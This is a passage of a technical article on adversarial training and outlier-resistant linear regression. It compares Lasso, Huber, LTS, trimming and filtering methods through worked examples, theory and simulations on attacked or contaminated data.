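For two records with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 1 and 3, the exact fits are (1 − t, 3 − t, t) for any t. The sum of absolute coefficients is smallest at t = 1, which gives (0, 2, 1). Under the maximum norm, α̂ is (0, 1), so δ̄ is 0.5. The adversarial solution stays at (0, 2, 1) up to that radius. It is (0, 0.2, 1) at δ = 0.75, (0, 0, 1) from about 0.78 to 1, and zero beyond 1. The threshold of 1 agrees with the earlier rule for the zero solution, since ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ is 4/4 here. By contrast, the Lasso misses the second response by exactly λ for any λ up to 2, so it never fits both responses exactly while the penalty is positive.

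Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same jump in simulated data with 60 records and 200 inputs, where the adversarially trained model's error on the training data fell abruptly to zero at the predicted radius.

An exact fit also reproduces the noise in the training responses, and whether that hurts depends on the problem. In the wheat data, each of the 1.1 million candidate inputs records whether one position in the genome differs from a reference sequence. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted one continuous trait from subsets of these inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the Lasso and maximum-norm adversarial training, each at the best λ or δ from a grid search, clearly beat the minimum-norm interpolator (the smallest exact fit) on test data. So adversarial training with a well-chosen radius prevented some overfitting at that size. As the number of inputs grew, the three methods came to perform about equally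 well, though the interpolator needed no tuning.

Huber's estimator and LTS do not help with this problem. If the 504 wheat lines have linearly independent input vectors, a model with 1,000 inputs can fit them exactly in infinitely many ways. The Huber loss and the trimmed sum of squares are zero for all of these fits, so minimising either one does not rule out enormous coefficients. An analyst would have to add a penalty, and the penalty, rather than the robust criterion, would prevent overfitting.

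### A radius that does not depend on the noise

The Lasso needs a λ large enough to outweigh accidental correlations between the noise and the inputs. If the responses come from a linear model with true coefficients β* and noise ε, the standard guarantee requires λ to exceed 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, where ‖·‖∞ denotes the largest absolute entry. Noise ten times as large therefore needs a λ ten times as large. With few inputs, an analyst can estimate the noise level from the least-squares residuals, but not when least squares fits the data exactly.

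For adversarial training under the maximum norm, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee when δ exceeds

δ* = 3‖Xᵀε‖∞ / ‖ε‖₁

The noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels. For normal noise and inputs bounded by M, a radius proportional to M√(log d / n) is enough with high probability, where d is the number of inputs. The corresponding λ for the Lasso is proportional to Mσ√(log d / n), so the analyst has to know the noise's standard deviation σ.

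A change of units shows why this works. If we multiply every response by 10 and keep the inputs and δ fixed, (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖*)² is 100 times as large at 10β as it was at β, so the best coefficients are exactly ten times the old ones. The Lasso coefficients scale this way only if λ also rises tenfold. In adversarial training, the penalty adjusts automatically because the factor multiplying ‖β‖* in the expanded loss above contains the mean absolute residual. The square-root Lasso has the same property because its solution is a Lasso solution with λ replaced by 2λ times the root mean squared residual. *Square-Root Clustered Lasso for High-Dimensional Linear Regression with Finite-Sample Theory* (2026) lists several later variants that share this property and adds one that also groups similar coefficients.

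The two guarantees bound the mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs. For the Lasso the bound is 8λ‖β*‖₁, and for adversarial training it is

8δ‖β*‖₁ · (‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β*‖₁)

The second part of this bound does not shrink with the noise because δ is set without using the noise level, but it falls faster than the first part as n grows. For large n, the required radius also exceeds the threshold δ̄, so the guarantee does not cover exact fits.

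On the wheat data, Ribeiro and colleagues tried a radius based on the formula for δ*, with random normal numbers in place of the unknown noise. Adversarial training with this radius performed about as well as a Lasso whose λ they had chosen by five-fold cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest). But they had replaced the factor 3 in the formula with 0.5 after finding 3 too conservative, so the radius still involved some tuning.

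### From the square-root Lasso to adversarial training

Stefansson and colleagues show that the Wasserstein DRO family, which becomes adversarial training at p = ∞, starts from the square-root Lasso. At order p = 2 the worst-case loss is

(√((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + δ‖β‖*)²

and under the maximum norm its minimiser is the square-root Lasso. The noise-level property holds for every order from 2 to ∞, with a radius that again depends on M, d and n but not on σ.

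With that radius and normal noise, the error at the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of records roughly halves it. If only some of the true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, the error falls as 1/n, so quadrupling the records quarters it. The condition rules out inputs so nearly redundant that quite different coefficients give almost the same predictions. The 1/n rate was already known for both ends of the family.

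Their simulations agree with both rates. With ten independent inputs, five of which mattered, the error fell as 1/n. With two inputs whose correlation approached 1 as the sample grew, it fell as 1/√n. They tried orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, and the order made little difference. These results are all for normal noise without outliers, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the order matters much for some problems.

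They also provide two solvers. One treats the problem as a game between β and the adversary and passes it to general-purpose software. The other, faster with many records, works for the maximum norm and alternates between simple steps. Given the current β, it computes the adversary's radius tᵢ for each record, then gives the record the weight

wᵢ = (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖₁) / |rᵢ|

and solves a weighted ridge regression for the next β. (A small constant keeps the weights finite when a residual is zero.)

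### Noise level and outliers

These weights show that the noise-level property has little to do with outliers. In adversarial training tᵢ is δ for every record, so the weight is 1 + δ‖β‖₁/|rᵢ|, which never falls below 1. Weighted least squares can also compute Huber's estimator, with weight 1 for residuals up to k and k/|rᵢ| for larger ones. In the five-record example, the wrong reading of 12 ends up with a weight of 1.04 under adversarial training, compared with 1.24 for the sound readings. Under Huber's method it gets 0.10, compared with 1 for the sound readings. Adversarial training therefore favours the sound readings, but only slightly.

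Least squares estimates also scale with the responses, and the method has nothing to tune, yet one bad record can change the coefficients by an arbitrarily large amount. So a method can scale correctly when all the errors grow together and still not resist a single large error.

An outlier can also distort the automatic adjustment of the penalty. Suppose the residuals of the 442 diabetes patients have a mean absolute value of 40 and a root mean square of 50, and a clerk then enters one response 20,000 too high. At the same coefficients, the mean absolute residual rises to about 85 and the root mean square to about 950. The implied Lasso penalty roughly doubles under adversarial training and grows 19-fold under the square-root Lasso. One typing error therefore shrinks the coefficients used for every patient, as though the whole data set had become noisier.

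Huber's method has the opposite strengths. It limits the influence of the typing error, but the right threshold k is proportional to the noise level, so the analyst must estimate that level or use a version that sets k from the data. The value k = 1.95 is right for 1% contamination and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation were 50, almost every residual would exceed that threshold. The loss would then behave like the absolute loss, which still resists response outliers but gives less precise estimates than least squares when the noise is normal.

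## Inputs altered after training: Gaussian regression under attack

Nobody attacked the models for the diabetes and wheat data. Suppose now that an analyst fits a model to clean records, and an attacker can then shift the input vector of each new record by up to δ in Euclidean length before the model makes its prediction. To keep the mathematics simple, let the inputs be independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. The response is y = xᵀβ* + ε, where β* holds the true coefficients and ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

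The clean risk of a coefficient vector β is its expected squared error on a new record. Its adversarial risk is the expected squared error after the worst shift the attacker can make. By the closed form from the five-record example, that shift turns a residual r into an error of size |r| + δ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length. The residual is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance

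s² = σ² + ‖β − β*‖²

This variance is the clean risk. The mean absolute value of the residual is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s, so squaring |r| + δ‖β‖ and averaging gives the adversarial risk:

s² + 2√(2/π)·δ‖β‖·s + δ²‖β‖²

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) start from this formula to work out how much clean accuracy a defender has to give up. The table shows both risks for a one-input model with β* = 1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5.

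| Slope | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.899 |
| 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.829 |
| 0.8 | 0.290 | 0.794 |
| 0.73 | 0.323 | 0.787 |
| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.845 |
| 0 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

At the true slope of 1, the three terms of the formula are 0.25, 0.399 and 0.25. At a slope of 0.7, they are 0.34, 0.326 and 0.1225. The flatter line fits a little worse, but the attacker can move its prediction by 0.35 instead of 0.5. The best slope under attack is about 0.73.

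Reducing the slope from its true value of 1 to 0.9 raises the clean risk by only 0.01 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.07. This happens because the clean risk is flat at its minimum, where the slope is 1, while the adversarial risk is still falling there as the slope decreases.

### Different targets

Least squares, Huber's estimator and LTS all converge to a slope of 1 on these data. For any slope, the residuals are normal, and the expected value of each method's criterion rises with their standard deviation. That standard deviation is smallest at the true coefficients, so all three methods approach them as the number of records grows. The least-squares slope typically misses 1 by about 0.05 with 100 records and about 0.005 with 10,000. Its adversarial risk settles at 0.899, so more data does not close the gap to the 0.787 reached by adversarial training with a radius of 0.5, which converges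 to a slope of 0.73.

Both answers are valid, 1 for estimating the true effect and 0.73 for predicting under attack.

The case for 0.73 assumes a well-informed attacker, however. To add to the existing error on every record, the attacker must know whether the residual is positive or negative, which depends on the noise in a response that may not have occurred yet. Someone who tampers with a sensor in advance may know x and even β*, but not the noise. The most this attacker can do is push the prediction away from xᵀβ*. The expected squared error is then σ² plus

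‖β − β*‖² + 2√(2/π)·δ‖β‖·‖β − β*‖ + δ²‖β‖²

In the example, this is 0.50 for the slope of 1 and 0.63 for the slope of 0.7, which reverses the ranking in the table.

Much of the theory uses this second measure, without the constant σ². Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, note that the measure suits an attacker who has no access to the future response. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, prove that, for independent inputs with variance one, the true coefficients remain optimal under this measure until δ exceeds √(2/π), or about 0.80 standard deviations of an input. A weak attack does not move the optimum because the term ‖β − β*‖ has a corner at β*, like the kink that held the slope at 2 in the five-record example. At δ = 1 the best coefficients are exactly half the true ones, and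 from δ ≈ 1.25 they are zero.

Adversarial training and outlier-resistant regression have different target coefficients if the attacker knows the noise, or if the attack is large compared with the ordinary variation of the inputs. Against a moderate attack by someone who does not know the noise, the target coefficients of Huber's estimator and LTS are also the most robust.

### How much to shrink

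Setting the derivative of the adversarial risk to zero shows how far the coefficients should move. For independent inputs with variance one, the best vector is β*/(1 + λ), where

λ = (δ² + √(2/π)·δs/‖β‖) / (1 + √(2/π)·δ‖β‖/s)

Both s and ‖β‖ depend on β, so one has to solve this equation numerically. In the example, λ is 0.37, so 1/(1 + λ) is 0.73. With unlimited data, ridge regression with penalty λ would give the same coefficients.

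Javanmard and colleagues extend this by minimising the adversarial risk plus a multiple of the clean risk. They show that the solution is always β* multiplied by a single shrinkage factor, which rises to 1 as the weight on clean risk grows. The best trade-offs between the two risks therefore form a curve, which in the example covers slopes from 0.73 to 1. A slope below 0.73 has higher adversarial and clean risk than a slope of 0.73. No algorithm can do better than this curve, even with unlimited computing power and data.

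Adversarial training reaches this curve when there are many records per coefficient. Javanmard and colleagues prove this in the limit where the number of records n and the number of coefficients p both grow, and then n/p grows too. Varying the training radius while the attacker's radius stays fixed traces the whole curve. With fewer records per coefficient, the risks lie above it. Javanmard and colleagues also give formulas for the risks at finite n/p, which closely matched simulations with 1,000 coefficients.

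Adversarial training may not reduce clean accuracy in small samples. When there were fewer records than coefficients, a small or moderate training radius also lowered the clean risk, through the same regularisation that helped on the wheat data. At ten records per coefficient, the clean risk was almost level for small radii and rose quickly at larger ones. An analyst who tests adversarial training on a small data set could conclude that it does not harm clean accuracy, then find that it causes large losses as the data grow.

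### Estimate first, shrink afterwards

Adversarial training estimates and shrinks in a single step. Xing and colleagues separate the two. Their first stage estimates the true coefficients and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs by standard methods, and their second stage computes

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ*

with the estimates in place of Σ and β*. The formula covers correlated inputs and inputs with unequal variances, and λ follows from an equation like the one above.

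When independent inputs have unequal variances, adversarial training shrinks the coefficients of the lower-variance inputs more. Suppose two inputs have variances of 4 and 0.25, both true coefficients are 1, and the outcome has no noise. An attack radius of 0.855 then corresponds to a ridge penalty of λ = 0.25, and the best coefficients are 0.94 and 0.5. The attacker's shift is large compared with the second input's usual variation, so relying on that input is riskier.

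Separating the stages lets the first one use what the analyst knows about the problem. If only a few true coefficients are nonzero, the Lasso can estimate them from far fewer records than least squares requires. Xing and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error of any estimator of the robust coefficients. In the general case, the bound includes a noise term of order pσ²/n. If only k coefficients are nonzero and the correlations between distant inputs fade, the noise term is of order kσ²(1 + log(p/k))/n. With 1,000 inputs, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 records, the two terms are 0.1σ² and about 0.006σ², ignoring constants.

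The limit remains even when the responses contain no noise. Ordinary least squares would then recover β* exactly from p records, but the best coefficients under attack also depend on Σ, which is still uncertain. Records without a response help reduce this uncertainty because they contain inputs.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, found that stopping ordinary gradient descent early gives some protection against these attacks. Gradient descent on the clean risk starts at zero and moves towards β*, fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. When all inputs are independent with variance one, every coefficient grows in the same proportion, so the path passes through the best shrunken version of β*. For other covariances, the best point on the path has at most 1.69 times the smallest possible adversarial risk.

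In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the path passes through the coefficients (1.00, 0.50). The adversarial risk there is 1.36, compared with 1.31 at the optimum and 1.46 for the true coefficients. These results assume unlimited data, and deciding when to stop still requires knowing the attacker's radius.

### When the norm does not match

Early stopping can fail badly if the attacker's limit is not Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a case with two independent inputs of variance one, where the attacker can move one input much further than the other. In one version, the attacker can move the first input by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1, and the true coefficients are 0.1 and 1. The first input contributes little to the prediction but accounts for almost all of the model's exposure to the attack. Dropping it leaves an adversarial risk of 0.036. Gradient descent always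 keeps the coefficients in the ratio 1 to 10, and no point on its path has a risk below about 0.91. Making the limits more unequal can make the ratio between the two risks arbitrarily large.

Rescaling the inputs to suit the attack repairs this case, and the factor of 1.69 then holds again. For other norms a suitable rescaling may be hard to find, so Scetbon and Dohmatob propose a two-stage estimator of their own. After estimating β* and Σ, it minimises

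(‖β − β*‖_Σ + δ‖β‖*)²

where ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv) and ‖β‖* is the dual norm. This differs from the adversarial risk only in the middle term, which has a factor of 2 instead of 2√(2/π). The two are furthest apart when both parts of the sum are equal, and even then their ratio is only 2/(1 + √(2/π)), or about 1.11. Apart from estimation error, the solution is therefore within about 11% of the best adversarial risk for any norm. Against the maximum norm with uncorrelated inputs, it pulls each coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the input's variance, and sets the small ones exactly to zero.

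The choice of norm matters even more when a model has many inputs. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) describes a model with m inputs that each carry a weak signal. The response has variance one, and each input is the sum of the response and independent noise of variance one, divided by √m. A predictor that gives each input the weight 1/√m has a clean risk of 1/m, so it becomes more accurate as inputs are added. The Euclidean length of its coefficient vector is always 1, but the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is √m.

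An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.01 can shift the prediction of a model with 100 inputs by 0.1, which gives an adversarial risk of 0.036. With 10,000 inputs, the clean risk is only 0.0001, but the attack can shift the prediction by 1, and the adversarial risk is 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting zero. If the whole change to the inputs were limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.01, the attack could barely affect either model.

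Part of this comes from scale. The typical size of one input falls as the number of inputs, m, grows, so a shift of 0.01 is 7% of an input's standard deviation with 100 inputs and 71% with 10,000. Ribeiro and Schön note that the attack also grows relative to the inputs in influential examples of fragile high-dimensional models, and that this is often left unstated. In their simulations with 200 records, the inputs were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. The risk under maximum-norm attack grew in proportion to m when they scaled the inputs to keep the typical Euclidean length constant, but hardly changed when they kept the typical largest input constant.

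Training under the right norm, with either the Lasso or maximum-norm adversarial training, also kept the risk from growing even with the unfavourable scaling. Ridge regression and Euclidean adversarial training with a small radius did not prevent this growth.

### What happens during training

These results concern the final coefficients. People usually train large models by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each record or small batch. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict the course of this training under Euclidean attacks as the number of inputs becomes large. Each step uses a fresh record and the exact worst shift.

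For the squared loss, training behaves approximately like ridge regression with a changing penalty and learning rate. The penalty is the λ given above, evaluated at the current coefficients. In the one-input example, it would fall from 4.2 when the slope is 0.1 to 0.37 when the slope reaches 0.73. The learning rate is multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·δ‖β‖/s, so it rises as the fit improves.

A learning rate that works for least squares can therefore fail in adversarial training. Without noise, least squares has a range of constant learning rates at which the coefficients always move closer to the optimum on average, but Sabelli proves that adversarial training has no such rate. An attack always leaves some error, so each new record still moves the coefficients, whereas least squares has zero error on every record at its optimum and the updates stop. If the ratio ‖β‖/s settles, as it did in the simulations,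 training ends at a ridge solution, which approaches the one Xing and colleagues derived as the learning rate tends to zero.

### Beyond linear models

A curved regression function does not remove the limit that more data cannot lower. Peng and Yang study functions about which one knows only how smooth they are. For squared error, measured against the true function, they prove that the best worst-case risk of any method is of order

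δ^(2·min(a,1)) + n^(−2a/(2a+d))

where d is the number of inputs and a measures smoothness. (At a = 1, the function cannot change faster than in proportion to the distance.) The second term is the usual cost of estimating a function from n clean records. The first is the cost of the attack, and it does not depend on n. If two inputs with different responses lie close enough together, an attacker can move both to the same point, and no model can then be right about both.

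With one input, a = 1 and δ = 0.1, the terms are 0.01 and n^(−2/3), which are equal at n = 1,000 records. Ignoring constants, more data brings little improvement beyond roughly that number. Peng and Yang's optimal method divides the input space into cells, fits a polynomial in each, and uses neighbourhoods at least about as wide as the attacker's radius. It is not known whether adversarial training is also optimal in this setting.

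Adversarial training of a neural network has to approximate the worst change to an input x, because the effect of a change Δ depends on x. In a linear model, Δ moves the prediction by the same amount at every x, so the worst change has a formula. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaces the network near x with a linear function and applies the linear solution for the maximum norm, moving each coordinate of x by δ in the direction that raises the loss. Other methods repeat smaller steps and recompute the direction each time.

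Such a search can miss the worst change. Take the function sin(10x) at x = 0, where the correct response is 0, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.3. The slope at 0 is 10, so the linear approximation predicts an error of 3 at x = 0.3, but the actual error there is 0.14. The largest error is 1, at x ≈ 0.157. A model trained against the changes a search finds may therefore have a low training loss and still be vulnerable to changes the search missed.

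Ribeiro and Schön prove that the linear problem's adversarial loss is also convex in β, so a standard solver finds its global minimum. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution even if the search for the worst-case perturbations is perfect.

An upper bound on the damage does survive. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the model f, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the size of the input change, then the squared error under attack is at most

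(|y − f(x)| + δL)²

In the linear case, L is the dual norm of β and the bound is exact. Ribeiro and Schön point out that nonlinear models have no matching lower bound. For sin(10x), L is 10 and the bound allows an error of 3, three times the true worst case. A small L is good evidence that a network resists small input changes, but a large L does not show that it is vulnerable.

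## Ten per cent of records replaced: a 40-variable simulation

In the Gaussian example, the training records were clean and the attacker altered inputs afterwards. Suppose instead that someone replaces a tenth of the training records before the analyst fits the model, and leaves later inputs alone. The analyst wants to recover the true coefficients β*. Pensia, Jog and Loh simulated this problem with 40 inputs in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2021), and You and Liu repeated the simulation with newer estimators in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026).

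Each simulated data set has 200 records. The true coefficient vector is a random vector of Euclidean length 1. The inputs and the noise come from symmetrised Pareto distributions, whose density is proportional to (1 + |z|)^−(1 + ν), and a moment of order m is finite only if m is below ν. The inputs have ν = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The noise has ν = 2, so its variance is infinite, although 99% of its values are below 9 in size. The contamination then takes two steps:

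1. Ten randomly chosen records receive an input vector in which all 40 entries are 10.
2. These ten records and ten others receive a response of 200.

The first ten are leverage points and the other ten are response outliers. Pensia and colleagues deliberately left the inputs of the second ten unchanged, because otherwise a method that removed every strange input would also have removed every wrong response.

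The error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated coefficients and β*, over 50,000 repetitions. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of exactly 1. Least squares had errors between 18 and 150, mostly because of the response outliers. In a rough calculation that treats the inputs as normally distributed, the response outliers typically contribute about 40 and the leverage points about 3. Huber's loss removes most of the response outliers' contribution but none of the leverage points'.

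### Why a cap on the residual is not enough

Huber's loss caps ψ(r) at the threshold k, which is 0.5 in both studies. It does not cap the terms ψ(rᵢ)xᵢ, which have to sum to zero, so a record's pull on the fit can be as large as 0.5 times the length of its input vector.

A response outlier has an ordinary input vector, with a length of about 3.7, so it pulls with a force of at most about 1.8. The ten response outliers pull in random directions, so their pulls largely cancel. A leverage point has an input vector of length 10√40, or about 63, so it can pull with a force of up to 32. All ten leverage points pull in the same direction, for a total of up to 316. Ordinary input vectors have an average component of 0.46 in that direction, so the remaining 190 records can pull back with a force of at most about 0.5 × 190 × 0.46 = 44.

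The terms can then balance only if the leverage points have residuals close to zero. Their predicted response is ten times the sum of the coefficients, so the coefficients must sum to about 20. The nearest vector to β* with that sum is typically about 3.2 away. Huber's estimator without any repair is therefore about three times as far from β* as a vector of zeros is. A smaller threshold k would not help, because k multiplies both the 316 and the 44.

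Pensia and colleagues recall the classical and more pessimistic result that altering both x and y in a single record can change a convex M-estimator such as Huber's by an arbitrarily large amount. You and Liu prove a related result for estimators that may discard the records with the largest losses. They let every record shift slightly and a tiny share change arbitrarily. For losses that grow without limit, including the squared, absolute and Huber losses, the estimate then stays close to its old value if and only if the estimator discards some of the largest losses, given some regularity conditions on the model and the data. To prove that discarding is necessary, they place a tiny share of the records at one point very far out on a much steeper line. Any moderate coefficients have such a large loss at that point that following the steep line gives a lower total loss, even though it fits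 all the other records worse.

### Weighting records by the size of their inputs

The most direct repair gives each record a weight that falls with the length of its input vector, so that the weighted product stays bounded. Generalised M-estimators, which date from the 1970s, do this by solving

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0

with, for example, w(x) = min(1, c/‖x‖). If we take c = 5 in the simulation, most ordinary records keep their full weight and each leverage point gets a weight of 0.08. The ten leverage points together now pull with a force of 25 instead of 316, which is less than the 44 available to the other records, so they can no longer force the fit to pass through them. But they still displace it. By a rough calculation, the displacement falls from 3.2 to about 1.1, which is no better than setting all coefficients to zero.

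This happens because an ordinary record's input vector has its length spread over 40 directions, while a leverage point's is concentrated in one. After weighting, a leverage point still counts for about ten times as much in that direction as an average ordinary record. The problem gets worse with more inputs, because ordinary input vectors get longer and c has to grow with them.

### Filtering by covariance

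Filtering looks for directions in which the inputs vary too much. Pensia and colleagues take the method from recent work on estimating means from corrupted data and apply it before the regression:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. Project every input vector onto that direction.
3. Remove records with large projections. The version with proven guarantees removes them at random, with a preference for large projections, and the version in the simulation removes one record at a time.
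4. Repeat until the remaining inputs vary by about the expected amount in every direction, or until a preset number of records is gone.
5. Fit Huber's estimator or LTS to the remaining records.

The ten leverage points raise the variance along their common direction from 0.33 to about 200, so the filter finds that direction first. Their projections there are 63, compared with an average of about 0.5 for ordinary records, so the filter should remove them first. It removes 30 records in total, and the other 20 are mostly records with large inputs. The filter does not use the responses, so most of the ten response outliers stay in the data, where Huber's cap limits their effect.

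Pensia and colleagues found that filtering significantly improved both Huber's estimator and LTS, whose error without filtering reached 16 in the worst repetition. You and Liu also report a substantial gain for Huber's estimator.

Filtering also discards useful records. A record with extreme inputs and a correct response contains more information about the coefficients than an ordinary one, and a filter that ignores responses cannot tell it from a harmful leverage point. Peter Huber objected more broadly to suppressing such records. In a textbook passage that Pensia and colleagues quote, he wrote that if the data contain sizeable minority groups, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them". Ten records with identical inputs and identical responses would be worth examining before anyone deleted them.

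### Trimming by residual

LTS drops the records with the largest residuals, whatever their inputs. In the simulation, a fit near β* leaves residuals of around 200 on all 20 corrupted records, so dropping 30 records can remove all of them. You and Liu study a generalisation based on the interval conditional value-at-risk (In-CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the losses between two quantiles. They set the quantiles at 1% and 85%, which with 200 records drops the two smallest losses and the 30 largest. With squared loss and no losses dropped at the lower end, the method is LTS.

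You and Liu compared this estimator with Huber's under the contamination described above, using both the squared and the absolute loss, with and without the filter. All the trimmed versions had lower errors than Huber's estimator, and the absolute loss without filtering had the lowest. Filtering slightly reduced the error of the trimmed squared loss but increased that of the trimmed absolute loss, probably because trimming had already dealt with the leverage points and the filter then removed sound records.

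This ranking contradicts the original study, in which Huber's estimator did better than LTS. You and Liu suggest that the difference may come from the algorithms. The trimmed objective is not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a poor solution. Pensia and colleagues alternate between setting aside the records with the largest residuals and refitting the rest by least squares. This can go wrong if the search starts from a fit that passes close to the leverage points, because their residuals are then small and the algorithm drops sound records instead. You and Liu write the objective as a difference of two convex functions, the sum of the 198 largest losses minus the sum of the 30 largest. At each step they replace the second function with its linear approximation at the current coefficients and solve the resulting convex problem.

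You and Liu also tested the estimators on real measurements of sailing yachts. Each of the 308 records has six inputs that describe a hull and its speed, and the response is a measure of the hull's resistance in water. The model predicts the response as the exponential of a weighted sum of the inputs. They trained on 184 records and replaced 0%, 5% or 10% of them. The replacement records had inputs about five standard deviations above the average and responses that followed an unrelated rule. The table gives the mean absolute error on 124 clean test records.

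| Method | Loss | 0% replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed (In-CVaR) | Absolute | 1.258 | 2.227 | 2.347 |
| Trimmed (In-CVaR) | Squared | 1.282 | 2.383 | 2.688 |
| Average of all losses | Squared | 0.685 | 12.055 | 13.155 |
| Average of all losses | Absolute | 0.718 | 5.967 | 9.497 |
| Average of all losses | Huber | 0.689 | 6.464 | 9.436 |
| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | Squared | 0.687 | 13.011 | 14.573 |
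| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | Absolute | 0.691 | 5.343 | 11.305 |

On clean data, least squares with a very light penalty has the lowest error, and the trimmed methods have nearly twice as much. They discard the 10% of records with the largest losses even when every record is sound. Most hulls in the data have low resistance and a few have very high resistance, so trimming probably removes some of the records that show how resistance rises at high speed. At 5% contamination, least squares instead has about five times the error of the trimmed methods. Huber's loss limits the damage somewhat, but its error still rises more than ninefold because the replaced records are leverage points.

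Trimming therefore protects against contamination but gives worse results on clean data, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely contamination is. The size of the loss on clean data will differ elsewhere, because this is one small data set with one kind of corruption.

### Losses that ignore distant records

Another option keeps all the records but uses a loss whose ψ falls back towards zero for large residuals. Statisticians call such losses redescending. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, analyse the one named after Roy Welsch:

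ρ(r) = (1 − exp(−τr²/2)) / τ, with ψ(r) = r · exp(−τr²/2)

For small residuals, this loss is close to r²/2. A record's pull on the estimate is largest at a residual of 1/√τ and then declines rapidly. In the five-record example, with τ = 1, the wrong reading would have a residual of 10 and a weight of e^−50 at the correct slope. That reading would change the estimated slope only after the twentieth decimal place, whereas it shifts Huber's slope by 0.25.

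Huber's estimator always has a bias of this kind, because each response outlier pulls on the fit with force k however far away it is. Hammouda and colleagues show in simulations with heavy-tailed noise that this bias is considerable when the outliers are large. They prove that Welsch's estimator can avoid it once the outliers are large enough.

The objective is again not convex, so the result depends on where the search starts. Hammouda and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the objective is strictly convex within a fixed distance of β*, and that common estimators such as Huber's land inside this region. The proof assumes that only the responses are corrupted. In this simulation, Huber's fit passes through the ten leverage points, so they have small residuals and nearly full weight under Welsch's loss. A search that started from that fit would probably keep them. Welsch's loss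 would be more likely to work if the data were filtered first or the search started from a trimmed fit.

### How the error depends on the corrupted share

Suppose an adversary may inspect the data and then replace a share ε of the records. How far the estimate can move depends on the tails of the inputs. In any direction v, any bad records that remain after filtering exert a total pull on Huber's estimate of at most k times the sum of their |xᵢᵀv|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(εn) times the square root of the sum of their (xᵢᵀv)². If the filter guarantees only bounded variance in every direction, the second factor is of order √n and the total pull is of order k·n·√ε. The opposing pull of the sound records is proportional to n times the displacement, so the displacement is of order k√ε.

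The bound improves when the inputs have lighter tails. If they have m finite moments, a share ε of sound records can account for at most about ε^(1−2/m) of the variance in any direction. A filter can limit the bad records to a similar share of the variance, and the displacement is then of order k·ε^(1−1/m). Pensia and colleagues prove this rate for inputs with a known covariance matrix and at least four moments, and the rate matches a known lower bound.

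The table compares the guarantees for several methods. The results for filtered methods come from Pensia and colleagues, the result for trimming without a filter comes from You and Liu, and the results for Welsch's loss come from Hammouda and colleagues. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors for Welsch's loss, the noise level, and the ordinary sampling error of order √(p/n), where p is the number of coefficients.

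| Method | What may be corrupted | Conditions | Error due to ε | At ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered Huber | x and y | Known input covariance, four moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Filtered Huber | x and y | Normal inputs, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Filtered Huber | x and y | Unknown input covariance | √ε | 0.10 |
| Filtered LTS | x and y | Four noise moments | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
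| Trimming without a filter | x and y | Four noise moments | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Welsch | y only | Noise with normal-like tails | ε | 0.01 |
| Welsch | y only | Noise with finite variance | √ε | 0.10 |

The rows for LTS and trimming look weak compared with trimming's strong results in the simulations. Pensia and colleagues do not know whether the slower rate for LTS is real or an artefact of their proof. Robustly averaging the corrections that the individual records suggest for the first estimate improves the rate to √ε. You and Liu note that the same step works for their estimator in the linear case. Their bound is for the exact minimiser of the trimmed objective, which the algorithm may not find, whereas Pensia and colleagues prove theirs for the output of the alternating algorithm.

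Both Pensia and colleagues and Hammouda and colleagues require ε to be below some constant that does not shrink as the number of inputs grows, but their proofs do not give its size. You and Liu's condition is stricter. For linear regression on inputs with variance one, they permit a share of at most order 1/p², which shrinks as the analyst adds inputs. In a simulation with one input, You and Liu discarded the largest 5% of losses, and the estimates were stable up to 5% contamination but broke down beyond it, so the analyst has to trim at least as much as the worst contamination expected. Pensia and colleagues likewise need only an upper bound on ε for their filter.

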